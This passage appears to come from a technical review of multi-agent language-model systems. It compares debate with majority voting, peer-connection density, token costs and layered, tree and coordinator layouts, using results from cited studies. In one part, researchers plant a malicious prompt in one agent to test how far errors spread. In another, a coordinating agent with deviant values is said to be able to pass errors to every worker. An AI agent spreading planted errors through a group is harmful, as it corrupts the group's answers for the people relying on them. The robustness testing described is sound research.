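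The combination beat the vote on all eight tests with both models. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 33.5% to 36.1% with one model and from 29.0% to 35.2% with the other. The comparison is somewhat biased towards debate, since the voters had neither the training nor the extra samples. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) describes another kind of training, which improves the agents' private critiques of what they read and shifts the debate in the same direction.

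### Answers gained and lost

The average effect of debate on accuracy can hide many gains and losses. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) ran two-round debates in groups of three agents, using ten combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Across three question sets, accuracy after debate was lower than that of the initial vote in 21 of 30 cases. All ten groups lost accuracy on common-sense questions, while six gained on school mathematics. The largest loss was on general knowledge, where a group of one Llama agent and two weaker Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28%.

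Among agents that changed their answers, more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no peer agreed with it. Wynn and colleagues also told agents that they would receive a payoff only for correct answers. This did not significantly reduce the harmful changes and in many cases increased them.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish three ways debate can change the group's answer. It can recover a correct answer that lost the first vote, find one that no agent had, or overturn a correct vote. Each row below shows the results for a group of four slightly altered copies of one model on 300 multiple-choice questions. Zhao and colleagues chose copies that complement one another, and for some groups they used an answer key to a separate set of questions to make that choice.

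| Group | First vote right | Vote wrong, some agent right | Recovered | Newly found | Spoiled | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no key | 217 | 35 | 16 | 2 | 6 | 229 |
| Qwen3-4B, key | 226 | 25 | 12 | 1 | 9 | 230 |
| OLMo-3-7B, no key | 166 | 44 | 16 | 2 | 9 | 175 |
| OLMo-3-7B, key | 162 | 46 | 12 | 1 | 6 | 169 |

Debate helped all four groups, mostly by recovering correct answers that one of the agents already had, though it recovered fewer than half of them. On a set of mathematics problems, debate lowered accuracy in every OLMo group, even though each group had correct answers to recover on 3% to 6% of questions.

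A fair test also gives the vote as much computation as the debate. With computation matched, ordinary debate among four Qwen3-4B agents averaged 74.8% across eight sets of questions, and a vote over 20 samples averaged 71.6%. Most of that 3.2-point lead came from one set of 60 questions on moral judgments, where debate scored 50% and the vote scored 30%. Without that set, debate led by 0.8 points.

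### When talking removes useful differences

Differences among agents can help a group more than talking does. In *The Interaction Tax*, Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) compared groups built from one model with groups that mixed Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The groups worked on 11 optimization tasks, such as packing circles or finding short routes, in which a program scores each solution. Each of the three models was best on at least one task.

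Compared with independent work, debate raised the scores of same-model groups by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 but lowered those of mixed groups by 0.078. Two other procedures in which agents read complete solutions also helped same-model groups and hurt mixed ones. Ann and colleagues call the loss in mixed groups an interaction tax. After one exchange, the average distance between agents' solutions fell from 0.315 to 0.229 because agents tended to stay close to the first solution they read. Mixed groups kept a small gain of 0.016 when the agents worked separately and a final agent then read all their proposals.

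Part of the reversal comes from comparing debate with a stronger baseline, since choosing the best of three different proposals already makes good use of a mixed group. The evidence is also limited, with five runs per condition. In a separate test on three tasks, mixing models raised scores by 0.188, but excluding one task nearly eliminated the benefit.

Criticism helped when the fault was easy to find. In a knapsack problem, where the chosen items must not exceed a weight limit, a critic can see that the total is too high and suggest an item to remove. Mixed debate produced a valid solution in 10 of 10 runs, and same-model debate in 2 of 10. Another task asked for a set of numbers with no three evenly spaced, and finding a violation meant searching many combinations. On that task, mixed debate produced a valid solution in 0 of 10 runs, and same-model debate in 6 of 10.

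Interaction can also narrow a group's ideas when there is no right answer. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that dense connections made agents converge sooner when writing research proposals.

### When agents need to communicate

In all these comparisons, every agent had the same question and the same information. A vote does much worse when each agent has only part of what the group needs, because no way of counting answers can supply the missing facts. For example, if five agents on a hidden-profile task are each right 20% of the time from their own share of the facts, and their errors are independent, a majority of them is right only about 6% of the time.

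The simplest remedy is to put all the facts into one agent's prompt. Agents need to communicate when that isn't possible, for example because the material is too long or because only some agents are allowed to see certain records. They also need to share results when their tools or skills differ, as when one agent can run code and another can search a company's files. Connected agents may still ignore what they receive, as the hidden-profile results showed.

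Some tasks also have to be divided among agents. If one agent writes a function and another writes the program that calls it, they must agree on its inputs and outputs, and voting can't fix a mismatch. Wynn and colleagues cite a system in which agents with separate memories exchanged structured messages and reached their goals in 60% fewer steps than a lone agent. That supports dividing the work, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from communication rather than from having more agents.

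### When to connect the agents

A designer should connect agents that have different information or tools, or whose tasks depend on one another. These agents can often share only the facts, results or specifications that others need, and withhold their conclusions until the end.

When all the agents answer the same question, the designer can run them unconnected on questions with known answers and count how often the vote is wrong even though at least one agent is right. If this is rare, there are few correct answers for debate to recover. If it is common and a program can check the answers, the program should choose among the independent answers without debate. If no program can check them, debate is worth trying when the agents can recognize good reasoning or point to specific faults.

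To improve on a vote, debate has to correct more answers than it spoils. Suppose the vote is right on 80% of questions, and on another 8% it is wrong but some agent is right. If debate recovers half of that 8%, it gains four points, and if it spoils 5% of the correct votes, it loses four, so it uses extra compute without raising accuracy. Zhao and colleagues measured similar average rates for ordinary debate, in which agents recovered about 53% of such answers and spoiled about 5% of correct votes.

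A designer who chooses debate should keep it short. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy was close to its peak between rounds 2 and 5. The software should also save every agent's first answer, because correct answers can be lost during debate. In the debates that Zhao and colleagues ran, at least one agent had the right answer on 84.0% of questions at the start, but on only 79.3% after five rounds.

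## Choosing how many peers each agent reads

In most debate experiments every agent reads every other, which also requires the most computation. Li and colleagues tested whether agents need to read that much by running debates among six agents in which each read five, four, three or two peers. These graphs have densities of 1, 4/5, 3/5 and 2/5, and the sparsest is the ring.

Agents sample their answers at random, so results can differ more between two runs of the same debate than between two graphs. To reduce this noise, Li and colleagues generated the first-round answers once and reused them on every graph, so any difference in the final votes came from the discussion. Most runs used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, and some used Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. The tasks included algebra problems from the MATH dataset, school word problems from GSM8K, and pairs of dialogues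 from which the agents had to pick the one people had judged less harmful.

| Peers read | Density | MATH | GSM8K | Harmlessness, GPT-3.5 | Harmlessness, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 64.0% | 84.5% | 67.5% | 60.7% |
| 4 | 4/5 | 67.5% | 83.5% | 67.0% | 62.2% |
| 3 | 3/5 | 63.0% | 86.5% | 67.5% | 60.4% |
| 2 | 2/5 | 66.0% | 84.5% | 68.5% | 61.7% |
| Vote without debate | 0 | 60.0% | 80.0% | 67.0% | 60.0% |
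| Input tokens saved by reading 2 instead of 5 | | 41.5% | 43.6% | 53.3% | 52.2% |

Reading two peers instead of five never lowered accuracy here, and it cut the input by about half. But on MATH, accuracy goes up, down and up again as agents read fewer peers. Li and colleagues also tried mathematics questions with images, and helpfulness labels with both models. Across the seven comparisons, three peers gave the lowest accuracy five times. This is more likely noise than a real effect, because it is hard to see why three peers should be worse than both two and four. Most runs used only 100 questions, so the 3.5-point difference between the best graph on MATH and the complete graph comes from three or four questions.

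### Good and bad company

Li and colleagues offer two explanations for why agents that read less don't necessarily do worse. One concerns the quality of what an agent reads. They define Q(n, p) as the probability that an agent answers correctly after reading n solutions, of which a share p is correct. To estimate it, they took three GSM8K questions, assembled sets of two to five solutions with different shares of correct ones, and sampled the agent's answer 100 times. Reading more solutions made the agent more likely to be right on questions that most agents got right, but much less likely on questions that most got wrong.

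The earlier model of independent votes gives the same pattern if an agent adopts the majority answer among its own and its peers'. On an easy question, where each answer is right with probability 0.7, the agent ends up right 78.4% of the time with two peers and 83.7% with four. On a hard question, where that probability is 0.3, it ends up right 21.6% of the time with two peers and 16.3% with four. Reading two more peers therefore raises accuracy by 5.3 points on the easy question and lowers it by the same amount on the hard one.

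Much of this influence on individual agents never changes the group's final answer. If most agents already get a question right, or most get it wrong, persuading the rest to join them doesn't change the outcome of a vote. This may be why accuracy varied so little with density, even though individual agents were quite sensitive to what they read.

Actual agents are also less even-handed than the agents in the model. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, put 2,500 multiple-choice questions to four open-weight models, showed each model six invented peer answers, and asked again. When three peers gave the right answer and the others each gave a different wrong one, the models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers. When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, they abandoned 62.9%. Six correct peers had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models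 corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%. Part of the gap probably reflects difficulty, since the questions a model got wrong were presumably harder for it. The invented peers also gave no reasons. The effect varied widely between models. Six peers agreeing on a wrong answer made Qwen2.5-7B abandon 95.5% of its correct answers, but Gemma-2-9B only 18.4%.

Cutting the number of peers an agent reads from five to two should protect correct answers only partly, because the first few peers exert most of the pressure. In another test by Qu and colleagues, six peers always replied, but the number who committed to an answer varied. Those who committed were split evenly between right and wrong, and the rest said they were unsure. With zero, two, four and six committed peers, the models changed their answer 25.3%, 31.2%, 31.5% and 34.9% of the time. The first two committed peers raised the rate more than the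 next four together. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in frontier models, where ten peers often swayed a model no more than five did, and in many cases less.

### Does longer disagreement help?

The other explanation is that sparse groups debate for longer. Li and colleagues counted the rounds before all six agents gave the same answer, because agents very rarely changed their answer after that. Sparser groups tended to take more rounds, which might allow a more thorough discussion.

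Sparse groups would take longer to agree even if the extra time did nothing for accuracy, because an answer has to pass through more agents to reach everyone. If longer disagreement improved accuracy, accuracy should have risen with each reduction in density, but it didn't.

A density experiment in *The Cost of Consensus* is a better test. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B answered hard arithmetic and exam questions, then revised their answers twice. Before each revision, every agent read answers from two, four or nine peers, or only its own previous answer.

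| Peers read | Accuracy, arithmetic | Agreement, arithmetic | Accuracy, exams | Agreement, exams | At least one agent right, exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.0% | 73.0% | 66.7% | 81.7% | 87.7% |
| 2 | 59.7% | 78.4% | 60.7% | 81.6% | 83.0% |
| 4 | 56.7% | 82.1% | 59.7% | 85.4% | 77.4% |
| 9 | 58.8% | 83.5% | 60.7% | 90.1% | 74.3% |

Agreement here is the share of agents that gave the most common final answer. Agents that read two peers still disagreed more than agents that read nine, and their groups were exactly as accurate on the exam questions.

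The last column suggests that disagreement helped preserve correct answers. At least one agent still had the right answer on 83.0% of the exam questions when each agent read two peers, compared with 74.3% when each read nine. The older models of scientific communities would predict this advantage for sparse groups, but a majority vote couldn't pick out the additional correct answers.

Adding rounds doesn't seem to help much either. Wang and colleagues ran eight agents that each read two peers. Their average accuracy over five sets of questions was 77.3% at round 3 and 76.9% at round 14. With a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 58.7% at round 3 to 54.7% at round 14. The one clear exception was GPT-4.1 on school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 91.3% at round 3 to 96.0% by the end. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) also found little benefit from more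 rounds, and a somewhat larger benefit from more agents. Going from two agents to six raised accuracy on MATH from 53.4% to 56.6%.

These are weaker tests, though, because extra rounds don't necessarily add disagreement. Between 70% and 90% of the three-agent debates run by Batra and colleagues froze after the first turn, depending on the model, and later rounds added text without adding argument. The main evidence that longer disagreement helps is the early observation by Du and colleagues that stubborn agents debated longer and gave better final answers. But a prompt that makes agents stubborn also changes how they weigh what they read, so the length of the debate may not explain the better answers. On balance, longer disagreement seems to accompany sparse connections without improving the vote much.

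### Following one answer through the graph

If connections spread right answers as well as wrong ones, an intermediate density of connections might be best. In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for that density by planting answers and tracking their effects.

They used six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles, and exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. Their agents work in sequence, unlike debaters, so every connection points forward and each agent waits for the ones it reads. The test for errors used 500 questions that the group had answered correctly:

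1. Change one agent's instructions so that it gives a wrong answer, and leave the other agents alone.
2. Run the group again and record whether its final answer is now wrong.
3. Do the same for each agent in turn.
4. Remove some connections at random and repeat, until the complete graph has shrunk to a chain.

The test for correct answers used 500 questions that the group had got wrong. It gave one agent the right answer, then added connections to a chain of agents until every agent was connected to every other.

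Let cᵢ be 1 if planting an answer in agent i changes whether the group is right, and 0 if it doesn't. With N agents, where agent i has degree dᵢ, the graph's score on one question is

(1/N) × Σ cᵢ/√dᵢ.

If three of six agents in a complete graph could each change the result, the score would be 3/(6√5), or about 0.22. A high score is good only when the planted answer is right.

The chain's score was up to 19% lower than the complete graph's for planted errors, and the complete graph's score was 10.5% higher than the chain's for planted right answers. The formula understates both gaps because it divides by √5 for every agent in the complete graph but by at most √2 in the chain. If the percentages are relative and the degree counts all of an agent's connections, a planted error tipped the chain at most about half as often as it tipped the complete graph, and a planted right answer tipped the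 complete graph at least 1.7 times as often as the chain.

Accuracy was highest when the graph was moderately sparse. Shen and colleagues conclude that such a graph blocks enough errors without blocking too many good answers. They add that a group would ideally have many connections around its accurate agents and few around the error-prone ones.

*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) derives a similar middle range from a model of how errors spread. In its simulations, each neighbour of an agent with a false claim adopted the claim one time in three. The claim therefore passed directly to an average of 0.67 other agents when agents had two neighbours, 1.33 when they had four, and 1.67 when they had five. This calculation assumes a message is equally persuasive however many others arrive with it. If each sender instead has a fixed amount of influence to divide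 among its neighbours, the model's threshold for early spread does not depend on how densely the agents are connected. Language-model agents may fall between the two cases, since one wrong message among five probably carries less weight than one among two.

The best density should also depend on how often the agents are wrong, which can't be measured by planting answers. Density may matter less than the rest of the procedure. When Shen and colleagues compared fixed layouts using GPT-4o, average accuracy over six sets of questions was 82.2% for the complete graph, 84.5% for the chain and 85.3% for a random graph. Multi-agent debate in the style of Du and colleagues scored 87.5%, although it has every agent read every other.

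### Combining a dense and a sparse graph

Shen and colleagues turned their finding into a method called EIB-Learner, short for error-insight balanced learner, which designs a separate graph for each question.

1. A small text encoder converts the question and each agent's role into a list of numbers.
2. Two graph neural networks, which repeatedly mix each agent's numbers with those of its neighbours, process these lists. One network treats the agents as a chain, to simulate the suppression of errors. The other treats them as a complete graph, to simulate the spread of good answers.
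3. Each network produces a score between 0 and 1 for every pair of agents. The score is high when the two agents' lists of numbers are similar in direction.
4. Another small network takes the question as input and produces two weights that add up to 1, one for each set of scores.
5. The software connects each pair of agents with a probability equal to the weighted average of its two scores.

Suppose a pair of agents scores 0.8 in the complete-graph network and 0.2 in the chain network, and the networks have weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The probability of a connection is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.56. Training uses 40 or 60 questions. The software draws graphs, runs the agents on them, and adjusts the networks to make the graphs that led to correct answers more likely.

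With GPT-4o, EIB-Learner averaged 91.4% on the six sets of questions, compared with 90.0% for the best earlier method of learning connections. Shen and colleagues also removed EIB-Learner's parts one at a time and measured accuracy on three of the sets. Average accuracy fell from 91.1% to 87.5% without the complete-graph network, and to 89.3% without the chain network. The denser network therefore contributed more, which is surprising if these systems work because their connections are sparse.

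Another result casts doubt on the idea that sparse graphs resist errors. When Shen and colleagues put a malicious prompt into one agent, accuracy fell by up to 11.8% in simple layouts such as chains and trees, but by only 1.2% with EIB-Learner. Messages in a chain can't bypass the altered agent, so a chain's resistance to errors may depend heavily on which agent goes wrong and how.

### Newer tests of density

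Later experiments give little reason to expect a sharp optimum. In *MOC* (2026), groups of agents wrote code for HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. Agents that read only their direct neighbours solved 82.9% of the problems at a density of 0.3, 84.8% at 0.5 and 84.1% at 0.7. The middle density was best, as in the experiment with planted answers, but the best and worst densities differed by only three problems. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), which measured belief rather than accuracy, the average number of peers explained none of the variation in groups' final average belief.

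These tasks may never have needed the connections. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several methods for choosing which connections or agents to remove with removing the same share at random. In groups of six, random removal preserved accuracy nearly as well. Zhang and colleagues argue that a single agent already does well on many of the usual tests. Accuracy on such a test will stay flat whatever a designer removes, so the result doesn't show how removal would affect tasks in which agents depend on one another. Wang and colleagues similarly found that, among eight agents that read two peers each, learned connections did no better overall than random ones.

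The number of peers alone doesn't determine whether a large group agrees, either. In *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels*, Hirota, Kanna and colleagues (2026) asked 50 agents to estimate the time of day at which an event peaked, a question with no correct answer. The agents formed a ring, and their starting estimates ran in order around the clock. Each agent read the nearest five or seven agents on either side, and the prompt asked it to give its own last estimate and its neighbours' estimates equal weight.

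In all 20 runs in which the model, gpt-5-mini, reasoned with low or medium effort, neighbours ended with similar times while the group still covered the entire clock. An agent at 6:00 stayed there because it read as many estimates slightly before six as slightly after, and these averaged to 6:00. Hirota and colleagues then rewired the graph at random, leaving every agent with the same number of peers, and all 25 of those runs ended in agreement across the group. The orderly starting estimates were artificial. Two further runs at medium effort with shuffled estimates ended in the same divided state, but they can't settle how much the orderly start mattered. Still, these agents read ten or fourteen peers each, far more than most debaters do. Checking agreement only between connected agents would have made the divided groups look unanimous.

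### What fewer peers save

A small calculation shows why reading 60% fewer peers saves less than 60% of the tokens. Suppose six agents answer once and then revise twice. The question, the instructions and an agent's own last answer come to about 150 tokens, and each peer message adds 100. In a complete graph, the total input is

6 × [150 + 2 × (150 + 5 × 100)] = 8,700 tokens.

In a ring it is

6 × [150 + 2 × (150 + 2 × 100)] = 5,100 tokens.

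The ring saves 41%, very close to what Li and colleagues measured on MATH. Peer messages make up 6,000 of the 8,700 tokens, or 69%, and removing 60% of that 69% leaves a saving of 41%. In general, the share of input saved is

s = φ × (1 − d′/d),

where φ is the share of the input that consists of peer messages, d the old number of peers and d′ the new one. The formula also works backwards. On the harmlessness labels with GPT-3.5, the saving of 53.3% implies that peer messages made up about 89% of the input, which is why the ring saved more there.

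The ring saves a smaller share of total tokens than of input tokens, because the agents still write as much. If each answer is 100 tokens long, both groups in the example write 1,800 tokens, and the ring uses 34% fewer tokens in total. If an output token costs four times as much as an input token, the ring costs 23% less.

Measured token use also rises linearly with the number of peers each agent reads. For the arithmetic questions in *The Cost of Consensus*, ten agents used a total of about 5,400 tokens plus 1,430 for each peer that each agent read. That gives about 8,300 tokens with two peers and 18,300 with nine, so reading 78% fewer peers used 55% fewer tokens. When the fixed part is large, density has little effect on the total. In *MOC*, raising the density from 0.3 to 0.7 increased total tokens by only 11%.

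Reported savings therefore need some care. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the tokens in all the prompts, their proxy for what a user pays, from the tokens passed along connections, which earlier papers on cutting connections usually reported. In the six-agent example, prompt tokens fall by 41% and connection tokens by 60%. Prompt tokens can even rise while connection tokens fall, if a method removes connections but makes the remaining prompts longer. Shortening messages uses tokens too. *MOC* also let agents read messages from two connections away, with a separate step to compress them. At a density of 0.7, the compression alone used 837,000 tokens, more than the agents themselves, and the group solved one more problem.

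The number of agents often affects cost more than the number of peers each agent reads. When Shen and colleagues increased the group from five GPT-3.5 agents to nine on 1,000 questions, the cost rose from $5.78 to $31.67 for the complete graph and from $4.18 to $15.38 for the chain. Accuracy rose by 0.9 points for the complete graph and 1.7 points for the chain.

### Picking a number

For a group of six to ten agents that all have the same information, having each agent read two peers is a sensible starting point. Reading more peers will increase agreement and cost more, so extra peers are worth adding only if there is evidence that they improve answers on the actual task. If a program can check the answers, even two peers may be too many, since in *The Cost of Consensus* the groups whose agents read no peers were the most likely to produce at least one correct answer.

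Two peers can be too few when agents hold different facts. On a ring of ten agents where each reads one neighbour on either side, a fact takes five revision rounds to reach the agent on the far side, but many debates stop after two or three. If each agent reads two neighbours on either side, three rounds are enough, provided the agents pass the fact on.

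## Arranging agents in layers, subgroups or around a coordinator

If each agent sees only two peers, the designer still has to choose which two, and which agents answer first. Those choices determine which agents work without seeing anyone else's answer, and whose mistakes can reach the final answer. In a debate, every agent has the same job, but in other arrangements some agents produce answers and others combine them.

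| Arrangement | What an agent reads | Who answers without reading anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | Every answer from the layer before | The whole first layer |
| Chain | The answer just before its own | The first agent |
| Tree | The answers of the agents directly below it | Every agent at the bottom |
| Irregular one-way graph | Whichever earlier agents connect to it | Any agent with no incoming connection |
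| Star with a coordinator | Workers read only the coordinator, which reads all of them | The coordinator, if it speaks first |
| Subgroups | Only members of its own subgroup, until the subgroups merge | The first speaker in each subgroup, or every member if they all answer at once |

### Layers that pass answers forward

The best-known layered design is Mixture-of-Agents. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) built it from six open-weight models. Six agents first answer the question separately. Six more agents, running the same models, each read the question and all six answers and write a new answer. A single agent then reads the second set of answers and writes the final one. This is a 6-6-1 layout in the notation of *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (2025), which lists the number of agents in each layer.

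Agents in the same layer never read one another, and no messages go back to an earlier layer. The six agents in the second layer read 36 messages in total and the last agent reads six, making 42, compared with 60 for six debaters in a complete graph over two revision rounds. *Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents Incentivizes Swarm Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that every agent in one layer is still connected to every agent in the next. Only the agents in the first layer therefore answer independently. If one of their answers contains a persuasive mistake, all six agents in the second layer read it, and the last agent may see six answers that agree because of it.

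On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions, the layered group scored 65.1%, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o, then the best single model. The score is the share of instructions on which a GPT-4 judge preferred the response over one from an older GPT-4, adjusted for response length. A well-written wrong answer can therefore score well.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of first-layer answers, with one agent combining them:

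| First-layer answers | From different models | All from one model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| 2 | 58.8% | 54.5% |
| 3 | 58.0% | 56.1% |
| 6 | 61.3% | 56.7% |

Most of the gain came from the second answer. Answers from different models helped more than repeated answers from one model, but the choice of model mattered too. Six answers from WizardLM led to a score of 63.8%, higher than with six different models. WizardLM was much worse at combining answers, scoring 52.9%. A designer should therefore test models separately for writing answers and for combining them.

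### Chains, trees and irregular graphs

Layers are one kind of directed acyclic graph, a graph with one-way connections and no loops. *From Agents to Edges* (2026) describes how software runs such a graph. Each agent waits for all the agents it reads from to finish, then receives their messages joined in a fixed order. Agents with no incoming connections receive only the task.

MacNet, a system from *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024), can run any graph of this kind. Its layouts include chains, layers, meshes with every possible connection, and irregular graphs with random connections. It has no central agent. According to *G-Memory* (2025), MacNet also places an "edge agent" on each connection to turn one agent's output into instructions for the next.

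Suppose six agents form an irregular graph. A and B read no other agent's output, C reads A, D reads A and B, E reads C and D, and F reads B and E before giving the final answer. If C and D agree, they may both be repeating A. Agreement between B and C is better evidence that their answer is right, because C reads only A and B reads no one else's output. A mistake by A can reach C, D, E and F, but one by C can reach only E and F. When connections are random, chance determines how far each agent's mistakes can spread, so a designer should list all the agents upstream of each one before deciding where to put the least reliable agent.

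*G-Memory* adopted MacNet's random layout because it was robust in earlier tests. The layout's advantage may be small, since a random graph scored less than one percentage point above a chain in the comparison by Shen and colleagues.

Having no loops guarantees that the work ends, but if F suspects a mistake in A's work, it can't ask A to check. *AnyMAC* (2025) criticizes acyclic designs for ruling out such repeated consultation.

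Agents in a chain have little to read, and the arrangement suits work that has to happen in order, such as writing a program, testing it and fixing it. But every agent depends on the one before it. If each agent passes on a particular fact with probability 0.9, the fact reaches the sixth agent with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%.

A tree has shorter routes. Suppose nine agents answer at the bottom, in three branches of three. One agent at the head of each branch reads that branch's three answers, and a top agent reads what the three heads write. A fact takes only two steps to reach the top, and has an 81% chance of getting there.

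However, the tree can choose the wrong answer even when most agents are right. If all three agents in one branch are right but only one is right in each of the other two, five of the nine agents are right, but two of the three branches report the wrong answer. Suppose each agent is right with probability 0.7 and errors are independent. A direct vote of all nine is right 90.1% of the time. Each branch is right 78.4% of the time, and a majority of the three branches is right 88.0% of the time. The top agent can match the direct vote if each branch reports how its members split, not only which answer won.

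### A coordinator and its workers

In a star, a coordinator usually divides the task, gives each worker a part, reads the results and decides what to do next. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared this centralized design with a single agent and three other kinds of group:

- Independent agents work alone, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
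- Decentralized agents all read one another over several debate rounds.
- Hybrid groups have a coordinator and also allow some messages between workers.

The experiments covered 260 combinations of design, model and task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All the tasks required tools and several steps. Each group had the same total computing budget as the single agent, so the single agent could take more steps than any one member of a group.

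| Task | Single agent's success | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

The changes are relative to the single agent, so the coordinator raised success in financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%. On a sixth set of tasks, which used the command line, the single agent succeeded 34.4% of the time, independent agents 35.0% and centralized groups 27.8%. The command-line and software results are the least certain because each combination was tested on only 20 problems.

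The ranking depends on whether the task divides into separate parts. In financial analysis, one worker can follow regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third studies operations, which gives the coordinator three useful reports to combine. In Minecraft, making a diorite wall means looking up the recipe, placing six blocks and crafting the item. One agent did this in three turns, but a centralized group assigned agents to research the recipe and check the inventory, which used up its budget without helping.

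Groups also tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is a rough guide, because the effect behind it is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for correlation among results from the same set of tasks, and the decentralized groups' gain on office work is an exception.

#### How much errors grow

Kim and colleagues report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in independent groups, 7.8 in decentralized ones, 5.1 in hybrids and 4.4 in centralized ones. These figures are estimates, based on records of the agents' work, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, so they don't mean that independent groups failed 17 times as often.

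A bound in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows why they couldn't. Suppose n agents each handle a separate part of a task, each is wrong with probability p, and any wrong part spoils the result. If errors are independent, the group fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which is never more than np. The group therefore fails at most n times as often as one agent, and the groups behind the reported factors had no more than four agents. With three agents and p = 0.1, the group fails 27.1% of the time, or 2.7 times as often as one agent. If a coordinator catches half the errors, the failure rate falls to 14.3%.

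Kim and colleagues put the actual ratio of group failures to single-agent failures at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates were 46.6% for a single agent, 37.0% for independent groups, 46.3% for centralized groups and 47.7% for decentralized groups. These rates imply a failure ratio of 1.18 for independent groups and about 1 for the other two. So on average, checking by a coordinator or peers roughly cancelled the errors that dividing the work added.

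Both kinds of checking reduced how often agents left out information they needed, from 24.1% of cases in independent groups to 11.2% in decentralized ones and 8.3% in centralized ones. Hybrid groups had the most coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at 12.4%. They also took 44 turns on average, compared with 28 for centralized groups and 7 for a single agent, but did not succeed more often.

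These results are not evidence against having unconnected agents vote. The independent design joined the agents' outputs without comparing them, so a correct majority could not overrule a mistake.

A coordinator limits errors only if it notices them. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tracked how errors spread through groups and found that they took over quickly in stars and highly connected layouts, and more slowly in decentralized groups. Kim and colleagues measured something different, which may explain why their ranking seems to contradict this result. Once a coordinator has accepted an error, it can send that error to every worker in its next instructions. An agent with deviant values would have the same reach if it were the coordinator.

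Adding more agents does not always improve performance either. Kim and colleagues describe the MacNet results as an S-shaped curve, with performance rising as agents are added and then leveling off, but they cite later work that found no universal pattern. In their own tests with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in groups of seven, while decentralized groups of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at a smaller size.

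### Leaders and the variety of ideas

A coordinator that assigns directions can also narrow what the group considers. Chen and colleagues studied this by having language-model agents write over 10,000 research proposals on 20 machine-learning topics. In most settings, three copies of DeepSeek-V3 discussed a topic for four rounds, then one of them wrote a proposal. Each setting had 50 separate discussions per topic and produced 1,000 proposals in total.

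Their main measure of diversity, the Vendi score, estimates how many distinct ideas a set of proposals contains:

1. A model converts each proposal into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The researchers calculate the similarity of every pair of proposals and arrange the results in an n-by-n table, where n is the number of proposals.
3. They divide the table by n and find its eigenvalues λᵢ, which describe how the variation is spread over independent directions and add up to 1.
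4. The score is exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

Identical proposals have a Vendi score of 1, and n completely unrelated proposals have a score of n. Two proposals with a similarity of 0.8 give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and a score of 1.38. When five PhD students judged which of two sets of proposals was more diverse, the score matched the majority's judgment 87% of the time.

The score compares proposals from separate discussions, so a low score means that groups that never communicated ended up with similar ideas. The score doesn't directly measure whether the members of one group agreed too soon.

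#### Adding agents

As groups grew from three agents to seven, the average Vendi score, which measures diversity, rose from 3.09 to 3.32, and it increased on 17 of the 20 topics. Diversity per agent, which is that score divided by the number of agents, fell from 1.03 to 0.47. Chen and colleagues interpret this fall as new agents increasingly overlapping with existing ones, but most of it comes from dividing by seven instead of three. If the score had stayed at 3.09, diversity per agent would have fallen to 0.44.

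There were 50 proposals per topic at every group size, so there is no obvious reason to expect diversity to grow in proportion to the number of agents. Adding four agents increased diversity by about 7%. A designer who wants many different ideas would probably do better to use those agents to run more small groups.

#### Leader-led and flat groups

In leader-led groups, a senior agent assigned a direction to each of two collaborators and wrote the final proposal. In one neuroscience discussion, the leader asked one collaborator about applications of brain imaging and the other about its limitations. Neither proposed another direction, and the second opened with "Building on Collaborator 1's point". The final title combined the subjects the leader had introduced. Agents opened turns with similar phrases of agreement in about 61% of leader-led sessions, and with phrases of disagreement in fewer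 than 1%.

Flat groups of agents playing first-year PhD students produced more varied proposals than leader-led groups. Their average Vendi score, a measure of diversity, was 2.76 within a topic, compared with 2.29 for the leader-led groups. With all topics pooled, the scores were 8.08 and 6.93. Groups of three experts, in AI, biology and medicine, had the lowest pooled score, at 4.65.

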